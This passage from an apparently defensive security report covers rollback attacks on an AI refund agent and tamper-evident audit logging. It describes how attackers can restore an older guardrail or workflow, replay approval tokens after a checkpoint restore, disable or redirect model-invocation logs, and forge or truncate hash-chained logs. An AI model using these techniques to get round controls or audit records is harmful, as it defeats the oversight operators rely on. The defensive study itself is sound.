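| Version 41, still valid | Keep its current files, since there is no update |
| Version 41, expired | Stop trusting it and report a possible freeze attack |
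| Version 42, still valid | Accept it and check the snapshot file in the same way |

If the maker signed version 41 at 9 a.m. on Monday, an attacker who starts a freeze at 10 a.m. can hide new releases until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. A shorter validity period would shorten the freeze, but a brief fault in the maker's signing system would set off alarms at every customer. The Update Framework lets the application decide how to respond. The shop would probably keep the agent running and alert staff, because if it stopped refunds, anyone who could block the connection could shut down the service.

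A thief with the timestamp key can sign new timestamp files that point to the same old snapshot. The freeze then lasts until the snapshot file expires, perhaps after a week. The thief could also sign a timestamp file numbered 1,000,000, after which the server would reject the genuine version 42 as too old. To recover from this fast-forward attack, the root key holders replace the stolen key, and clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files when they see that the key has changed.

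These checks have weak points:

- A new server has no memory of version 41, so it will accept version 40 if that file hasn't expired. Agents often run on machines that start from a clean image each time.
- The expiry check relies on the server's clock, and an attacker who can set the clock back can prolong a freeze.
- The programmers may have made a mistake. Vulners' *GHSA 66X3 6CW3 V5GJ*, a copy of a security advisory, describes a TUF client, go-tuf, that did not check correctly for rollback in any role except root.

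In the specification's 2024 text, a client that receives the same version number again stops without an error before it reaches the expiry check. A client that follows only those steps could miss a freeze, so it should also check the expiry time of its stored file. Serving an old file and an expired one to a test machine is an easy way to find out whether the version and expiry checks work.

### Older parts in a current agent

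An agent has more parts to roll back than an ordinary program. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the baseline for an agent's release can include its prompts, runtime images, tools, permissions and approval policies. At the shop, these parts have separate version numbers, and some are in different systems.

| Part | What an older version could bring back |
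|---|---|
| Workflow | Refunds without a limit |
| Prompt | An instruction that support managers removed because customers exploited it |
| Guardrail | Filters that miss some card numbers |
| Tool list | A tool that the shop dropped for security reasons |
| Model | A model that follows injected instructions more readily |
| Permission policy | Access for a contractor who has left |

An attacker can remove an agent's protections by rolling back only one part of it. Suppose a shop improves its guardrail to catch card numbers, then removes the line in the prompt that told the model never to repeat them. If an attacker restores only the old guardrail, the agent has neither protection, even though staff approved the old guardrail and the current prompt at different times. They never approved the two together.

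With three signed versions of each of the six parts, an attacker can assemble 3^6 = 729 different agents. If the shop changed every part in each release, it approved only three of these agents.

TUF's snapshot file would rule out most of these combinations, but it records only which files were current together. An automatic signature on the snapshot doesn't show that anyone tested the combination. If support managers publish a new prompt on Monday and finance staff publish a new limit on Tuesday, the next snapshot will contain both, whether or not they work together.

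### One manifest for the whole agent

The shop should therefore have its approvers sign one manifest for each release, listing the exact version and digest of every part. Hossen's manifest binding does this for the files in a repository. The agent's manifest also has to cover the model, the permission policy and any settings kept outside the repository.

Two recent designs show what such a manifest could contain. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), the operator signs a manifest for each tool that includes digests of the tool's description, program and configuration, the identities of the services behind it, and the policy's sequence number. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent's certificate names its model version and contains a digest of its full set of skills. The agent loses access if its current skills produce a different digest. For closed-source tools,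 however, this design covers only the public description, so it would not detect that the parcel tracker was running older code.

A matching digest also doesn't show that the manifest is the latest one. An attacker who restores last month's manifest and files will pass every comparison. The manifest therefore needs its own version number, which only goes up, and the servers have to remember the highest number they have accepted. Makers of small devices face the same problem. *IETF's A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from an internet standards body, requires such a number in every firmware manifest. It lets the maker use the current time as the number instead of maintaining a shared counter.

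On a hosted platform, one call can move an alias back to an earlier version, so the shop's automatic configuration check should compare the alias's target with the latest manifest. If the check compared the target with every version the shop has ever approved, it would accept version 9.

### Approvals and credentials after a restore

Many agent products save checkpoints, which record the state of a run so the agent can resume after a failure. Restoring a checkpoint also restores the approvals the agent held when it was saved, but it can't undo what the agent has done since.

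Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ACRFence* how a malicious employee could exploit this. The employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager grants a single-use approval token. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the point just after it received the token, then directs it to delete another customer's data. In their test, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows from the design, because using a token doesn't change its signature.

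In a payment test, the agent generated a random reference for each transfer so that the simulated bank could recognise a repeated request. After a restore, the agent generated a different reference for the same transfer, and the bank paid again in all ten trials, compared with none of the ten trials without a restore.

Changing when the agent's state is saved doesn't solve the problem of repeated or skipped actions. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each between the action and the save. When the workflow acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, usually because the agent could repeat the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action it had never taken. The service that carries out the action has to recognise repeats. For refunds,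 ordinary software should create a payment reference from the case number and the approval, so that the model can't change it, and the payment service should record each reference it has paid.

Some products can also restore different parts of an agent from different moments. Wu and colleagues found inconsistent restored states in 489 of 694 benchmark runs on the coding agents Hermes and Cline. That count includes any inconsistency that could change a task's outcome, and how far an attacker can exploit an inconsistency depends on the application. In one attack, the researchers restored a project's malicious files while the agent kept the passing result from a scan of the cleaned files, and the agent released the malicious version as verified. They also used malicious skills to build attacks exploiting a sample of 30 recovery failures they had confirmed, and all 30 attacks succeeded.

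*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a general rule for restored software. An agent that returns to an earlier version becomes a new generation with a new number, even if its files are identical to the old ones. It needs a new authorisation and doesn't get back budget it has already spent. If the refund agent may pay out $5,000 a day and has already paid $4,800, it can pay only $200 more that day after being restored. Zhu and Wang prove that old authority cannot return under this rule, as long as every protected action goes through a trusted component that keeps the records. Their prototype does not verify who is calling it, so a real deployment would have to add that check.

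The same applies to revoked keys. If the manifest records which version of each key the agent uses, as *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* suggests, a restored manifest will list old key versions. The shop has to replace those entries and keep its list of revoked keys outside the system it restores. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after a database restore.

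### Evidence of real attacks

There seems to be no public report of an attacker rolling back a deployed agent's software or configuration. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because moving a label back to an approved version looks like routine maintenance. In the closest incident, a July 2025 update accidentally brought old instructions back into use in Grok.

The checkpoint attacks took place in laboratories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback a new attack surface. It found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back. Few researchers have therefore had a rollback mechanism to test.

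The evidence from other software is much stronger. It includes the 2008 study of package managers and 2024 work by the security researcher Alon Leviev, who showed that an attacker with administrator rights could replace Windows components with older, vulnerable ones while Windows still reported that it was up to date. Agents are probably no harder to roll back, since so many of their parts have no version check.

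### Recovery from a bad release

Operators sometimes need to restore an earlier version quickly. Suppose manifest 20 works well, but manifest 21 contains a faulty prompt that makes the agent approve ineligible refunds. A server that has accepted 21 will refuse 20, which blocks an attacker's rollback but also prevents operators from restoring the working version.

The shop can resolve this by signing manifest 22 with the contents of manifest 20. Every server will accept it because the number has gone up, so nobody has to switch off the rollback check. TUF allows the same approach because the version number that must increase belongs to the signed list, and a new list can include an older package.

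A new manifest needs signatures, and the approvers may be asleep. They can sign manifest 22 before 21 is released, so that night staff can publish it but not alter it, as with the known-good baseline on Bedrock. Once 21 has proved sound, the next release should be number 23, so that the servers will reject the unused 22. Manifest 21 also has to stop at the moment 22 starts. Zhu and Wang warn that if stopping one and starting the other are separate steps, a crash between them can leave both versions running.

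A minimum safe version protects new servers, which have no record of earlier releases. If manifest 15 was the first with the refund limit, the shop can build the number 15 into the image every server starts from. The servers will then reject manifest 14 even on their first day. The minimum should only rise, and an administrator who can publish releases should not be able to lower it.

The minimum doesn't stop someone from putting an old workflow in a new manifest. A tired engineer, or a malicious one with enough signatures, could put version 9 of the workflow into manifest 24. The servers would accept the manifest because its number is high enough, and the refund limit would be gone. The shop therefore also needs a list of withdrawn versions that identifies each file by its digest. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry for agents that marks each version as active, deprecated, retired or revoked,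 and records the time and reason for every change. The refund agent's servers should refuse a revoked file whatever manifest contains it. The list must also have an expiry time, because an attacker could otherwise hide a withdrawal by freezing the list at an older copy.

### A delay before each update

Delaying an update gives other people time to discover that it is malicious. The table applies four delays to the releases described earlier and to Cursor's fix for CVE-2025-54136, released on 29 July 2025.

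| Delay | Nx Console (11 minutes) | Cline (8 hours) | Claude Code extension (11 hours) | Amazon Q (6 days) | Installation of Cursor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | 29 July |
| 1 hour | Avoided | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | 29 July |
| 1 day | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Exposed | 30 July |
| 7 days | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | 5 August |

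A one-day delay would have avoided three of the four malicious releases, and users would still have received Cursor's fix two days before the official record of the flaw became public on 1 August. A seven-day delay would also have avoided the Amazon Q release, but it would have left Cursor users with a publicly known flaw for four days. They would have received the fix on the day Check Point published its account of the attack.

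Four incidents and one fix are too few to determine the best delay. The fix was also an easy case, because Cursor released it before the details became public. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw when the maker fixes it, even a one-day delay may be harmful. For ordinary updates, a day seems a sensible default, and a week is harder to justify for software that handles untrusted content.

Urgent fixes need an exception to the delay, but a release's own "urgent" label must not be enough to qualify it, because an attacker who can publish a malicious version can also label it urgent. A person at the shop should confirm the flaw from a separate source, such as the public vulnerability record, before skipping the delay.

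The client should count the delay from when it first saw the update's exact digest. The altered Claude Code extension used the version numbers of real releases, so if a client counted from Anthropic's release date, a copy that an attacker altered two days later would already look old enough to install. The client should also keep downloading the timestamp file and the list of withdrawn versions during the delay, and check both just before installing. Otherwise, it could wait a day and then install Cline 2.3.0, even though the maintainers had since marked it as a version to avoid.

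If every company waited to install new releases, fewer victims would notice a bad one. This may matter less than it appears to, since StepSecurity's tools detected the April 2026 worm within minutes. Companies can also use the day's wait for their own checks. In The Hacker News, Plate advises users to watch for a release that lacks the attestations earlier versions had. But an attacker who expects a delay can write code that does nothing for a week, much as the Deadbugz server behaved normally for its first three calls.

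Some updates also bypass the package installer. According to *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent can pick up new tool code when its software looks up a package again, when a tool server restarts, or when the agent reconnects to an MCP server. The shop can apply its delay to the first two by pinning the versions of tools it runs itself. But it can't delay a change to the parcel tracker, which runs on the delivery company's server.

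## How logs are attacked and protected

Someone could point the refund flow's alias at version 9 for an hour, let it pay out some very large refunds, and then move the alias back to the approved version. The running configuration would no longer show what happened, so the shop would have to work it out from its logs, which the same person may be able to edit.

### What an investigator needs

An investigator has to connect each refund to the set-up that produced it, which requires records of every change to the control plane and every action the agent took.

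| Record | What it should contain | Example from the hour in question |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The person and the session | Release manager, session opened at 1:52 a.m. |
| Change | The object, with its digest before and after | Workflow behind the alias: digest of version 12, then digest of version 9 |
| Change | The approval it relied on | None |
| Action | What the agent did, with amounts and recipients | Refund of $1,900 on a named order |
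| Action | The versions in force at that moment | Workflow 9, prompt 7, and the current model, tools, guardrail and limit |

The two digests let an investigator check the change records against each other. The digest after one change should equal the digest before the next change to the same object. If it doesn't, the log is missing a change made in between.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for each action. The record contains the action the model proposed, the policy check and policy version, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also identifies the documents the agent used and any other agent that delegated the task, and includes digests of the agent's program, tools and skills. The refund agent's records should include the number of the signed manifest, because the manifest also identifies the workflow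 and the prompt.

Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an IETF draft on agent identity requires logs to name the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log that met only this minimum would show that the agent issued a refund, but not the amount or the recipient.

Zhao also distinguishes a confirmation from an authorisation. An "approve" click recorded in the agent's own chat window shows only that the click came from a particular person's account. If a separate server issues a permission naming the exact recipient and file, the evidence is better because an investigator can compare that permission with what the agent did.

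### The configuration log and the model-call log

On Bedrock, CloudTrail logs configuration changes, and a separate log records model calls. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the model-call log contains the full request and response for each call but is off by default.

The two logs help investigate different attacks. If an attacker edited the prompt and later restored it, the model-call log would still contain the altered text, since the agent sends its prompt with each request. If an attacker changed the refund limit in a condition node, the model calls might look normal, and the investigator would need the configuration log. The model-call log also contains customers' messages, so someone with only read access to it may be able to steal valuable data.

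### Attacks on the records

An attacker with the right permission can switch off the model-call log with one API call, and the agent goes on answering customers as before. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a copy of another Elastic rule, warns that this one change can stop every alert that depends on the log from working.

Shparaga says in The Hacker News that an attacker with permission to change the logging settings can also send the records to storage they control and receive every later prompt. But AWS supports only destinations in the same account and region, so the attacker presumably needs access to storage inside the victim's account, which makes the theft harder. Redirecting the log still hides it from the staff who normally watch it.

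An attacker who wants to remove older evidence needs permission to delete stored files or log streams. Shparaga lists such deletion as another route. Both changes to the logging settings appear in CloudTrail, and the Elastic rule raises an alert for them. Deleting a stored log file may leave no such trace, because AWS classes operations on stored files as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns this on. The shop could then find a gap in its model-call log and have no record of who caused it.

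An attacker who controls the program that writes the log can also add false entries, for example by attributing a change to a colleague or inventing an approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the conclusion of earlier research that once an attacker fully controls the machine, no logging method can guarantee the truth of what the machine writes afterwards. Logging can then protect only the earlier entries.

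An attacker can hide behind a shared account without access to the log. If four developers use one account, the log correctly names the account but doesn't show which of them acted. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* explains that each record of a configuration call identifies the kind of credentials used and whether the caller acted for a user of AWS's central sign-in service. These details are useful only if each person has their own login. The agent also needs its own account, or nobody can tell its actions from the staff's.

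### Hash chains

A hash chain makes edits to a log visible. The log's software computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

where e(i) is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each result depends on the entry and on everything before it.

Suppose the log has four entries, and somebody changes "version 9" to "version 12" in the second one. A checker recomputes the hash chain from the start and compares it with the stored hashes.

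| i | Original entry e(i) | Does the recomputed h(i) match the stored one? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release manager points the alias to version 12 | Yes |
| 2 | Release manager points the alias to version 9 | No |
| 3 | Agent refunds $1,900 | No |
| 4 | Release manager points the alias to version 12 | No |

The attacker can get around this by also recomputing h(2), h(3) and h(4), since the calculation needs no secret. The forged chain is then internally consistent, and somebody can detect the forgery only by comparing its h(4) with a copy of the genuine h(4) that the attacker couldn't reach.

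Deleting the end of the log takes even less work. If the attacker deletes entries 2 to 4 with their hashes, the remaining log is the same as it was before the attack, and every check succeeds. A reader can notice the loss only if they know that there were once four entries or hold one of the missing hashes.

*aiAuthZ*, a system that runs outside the agent's machine and decides what the agent may do, deals with both problems in the same way, by numbering each row of its chain and giving operators the latest hash to store elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026) states that only this outside copy would expose a privileged user who rewrote the whole table.

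CloudTrail customers can choose to receive an hourly file that lists that hour's log files with their hashes, as AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes. AWS signs each of these files, and its *CloudTrail digest file structure* adds that each also contains the previous file's signature, which links them in a chain. An administrator at the shop might be able to delete the files but couldn't forge AWS's signature on replacements. AWS's checking tool works backwards through the chain and reports any period it can't validate. Staff should also be able to notice when the most recent files are missing, because a new one is due every hour.

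### Merkle trees

A reader checking a long chain has to go through every entry since the last hash they trust. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) calculated that proving one event belonged to a log of 80 million might take an 800-megabyte file. The paper's Merkle tree design needed 3 kilobytes.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. For eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then each pair of neighbouring hashes, then each pair of those results, until a single hash, the root, remains. The root changes if any entry changes. H(1–4) means the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, and so on.

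An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the log's keeper supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, H(1–2) and H(5–8). The reader then takes these steps:

1. Hash entry 3 and combine it with the hash of entry 4 to get H(3–4).
2. Combine this with H(1–2) to get H(1–4).
3. Combine this with H(5–8) to get the root.

If the result equals the root the reader already trusts, entry 3 is in the log unchanged. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 hashes.

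A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains all of an older one. Suppose the reader saved the root, H(1–4), when the log had four entries. The log now has eight. The keeper supplies H(5–8), and the reader combines it with the saved root. If the result matches the new root, the reader knows the first four entries haven't changed, without having to see them. Logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes. A keeper who altered entry 2, or cut the log back to one entry and started again, couldn't produce a valid proof.

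In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. A shop's refund agents would be unlikely to produce events faster than that.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest keeper can maintain two trees. The keeper shows the finance team, who saw the refunds go out, a tree that includes the hour on version 9, and shows the auditor one in which version 12 ran all night. Both readers get valid inclusion and consistency proofs because each tree is internally consistent. They would discover the fraud only if they compared their roots.

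Independent witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after receiving a valid consistency proof. Readers reject any root that too few witnesses have signed. If the shop requires signatures from two of three witnesses, any two such pairs share at least one witness, as quorums do in Byzantine agreement. The keeper could therefore get both trees accepted only if at least one witness signed both.

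Crosby and Wallach achieve the same thing by having auditors exchange the roots they have received. Their design assumes that at least one auditor is honest and that whoever adds an event immediately passes on the resulting signed root. The keeper can also publish its roots in a place where everyone sees the same ones.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle-tree logs to record the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. The logs are public, so a website's owner can search them for certificates they never requested. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes the same kind of log for agents' actions, reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

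In June 2026, the IETF published a more general standard, usually called SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that logs signed statements about software or other goods. An issuer submits a signed statement. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission policy, then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. The service must also log its admission policy, so it can't quietly relax its rules.

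The shop could register each signed manifest this way and have its servers refuse any manifest without a receipt. Administrators who collected enough signatures could still release a malicious manifest, but the log would contain permanent evidence of it.

Parts of the system were unfinished when the standard came out. Birkholz and colleagues require the service to show everyone the same sequence of statements, but they leave the choice of tree and its security analysis to other documents. IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), which describes the web interface through which customers would register statements, was still a draft in May.

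### Write-once storage in a separate account

Many companies will find a second account simpler than a network of witnesses. Write-once storage accepts new files but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain kept in such storage sufficient for internal audits.

The refund agent's administrators should be able to add records to the log account but have no other rights there, and the log account's administrators should have no rights over the agent. If the shop stores the logs on its own machines, a person with full control of the disks can get around a lock that only software enforces. With a cloud provider, the shop's staff can't reach the disks, but the shop has to trust the provider.

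Bedrock doesn't send the model-call log directly to another account, so the shop has to copy the records across. An attacker can alter or delete records before they are copied, but has much less time to do so if the shop copies them every minute rather than every night.

Write-once storage can also preserve personal data for longer than the law allows. The shop can encrypt the sensitive part of each record and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The hash chain stays valid if checking it doesn't require the readable text. *aiAuthZ* has a variant for ordinary databases that clears the encrypted columns of old rows but keeps each row's digests and decision.

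### Audit records built for agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a working version of their recorder and measured the overhead of each layer of protection. The recorder chains its entries and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events. It then writes the tree's root, linked to the previous root, to a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. The table gives results for simulated agent runs. A fork is a second version of the log for a different reader.

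| Set-up | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logging | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured record and hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| The same with Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| The same with public roots | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

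The full system takes about 27 microseconds longer per event than plain logging, which is negligible compared with a model call that lasts seconds. Preparing a root for publication takes roughly 30 milliseconds, but this is done only once per 100 events and can run in the background. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

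The researchers tampered with each log at ten positions. The hash chain missed the change at the very end, as expected from the four-entry example. The Merkle tree caught all ten, but that result seems to depend on the attacker leaving the tree's stored hashes alone. Someone who controls the machine could recompute those hashes too, until a root has been sent somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the system logs one event a second and sends out a root every 100 events, the attacker has up to 100 seconds to do this.

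The structured format also made searches more precise. In one simulated incident, a keyword search for a policy check returned 79 lines, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records returned only that one. The researchers wrote both the questions and the format, so an investigator with a real incident may see a smaller gain. They tested real agent runs only for speed and storage, using just 38 events.

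Other designs differ mainly in what they sign and who has to be trusted. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that seals the complete record of an agent's run, with a timestamp from an outside authority and a separate Merkle log for each customer. Tallam reports that the tamper-evident audit log in the five-plane architecture worked as designed, but tested it only in a reference implementation, without a live agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log inside the operator's systems can reveal tampering but still leave outsiders dependent on the operator. For a dispute between the shop and the delivery company, at least one root has to be stored somewhere that neither controls.

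### Missing and false entries

All these methods protect entries once they are written. If the agent makes a payment by a route that bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it and still passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their aims.

Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The log's valid signature doesn't help determine which of these happened.

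More generally, Zhao proves that a log written by an agent and its operators cannot, on its own, establish a firm's claim that a person approved every action, however strong the log's cryptography. The log would look the same if the agent had taken one more, unapproved action and left it out. One action can be enough to disprove the claim, provided that a complete list of approvals contains none that covers it.

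The remedy is a second record kept by someone else. For refunds, the payment service already keeps one, and the shop should compare it with the agent's log in both directions. A payment missing from the log points to an unrecorded action, while a logged refund with no matching payment may be a false entry or a failed transaction. Zhao cites a test in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the program caught all 28. The test was small, but the reasoning gives grounds to expect the same result. As with SAGA's verifier, the comparison works only if no single administrator controls both records.

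Transparency logs have the same limits. According to the IETF standard, registering a statement shows only who made it, and issuers can make false statements or withhold some. Servers that require a receipt at least prevent the shop's staff from running an unregistered manifest.

### Regular checks and prompt alerts

Crosby and Wallach put one condition on their whole design: "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." A log keeper who knows nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught. The shop should run its checks on a schedule, from an account outside the agent team's control, and include some old entries picked at random so that the keeper can't predict which ones will be checked.

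These checks reveal tampering with the log, but an attack recorded in an intact log can go unnoticed until someone reads it. The log may show the alias moving to version 9 at 2 a.m. and back at 3 a.m., but if finance staff don't read it until Friday, the refund money will be long gone. The shop therefore needs its alerts on alias moves, which should also cover changes to the logging settings and go to someone other than the person who made the change.

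An alert on suspicious entries won't go off if those entries never reach the log. The shop can have a small program write a test entry every few minutes, with an alarm run from a separate account that goes off when one is missing. If entries stop arriving, staff can pause refunds until the log works again and check every payment made during the gap against the payment service's records.
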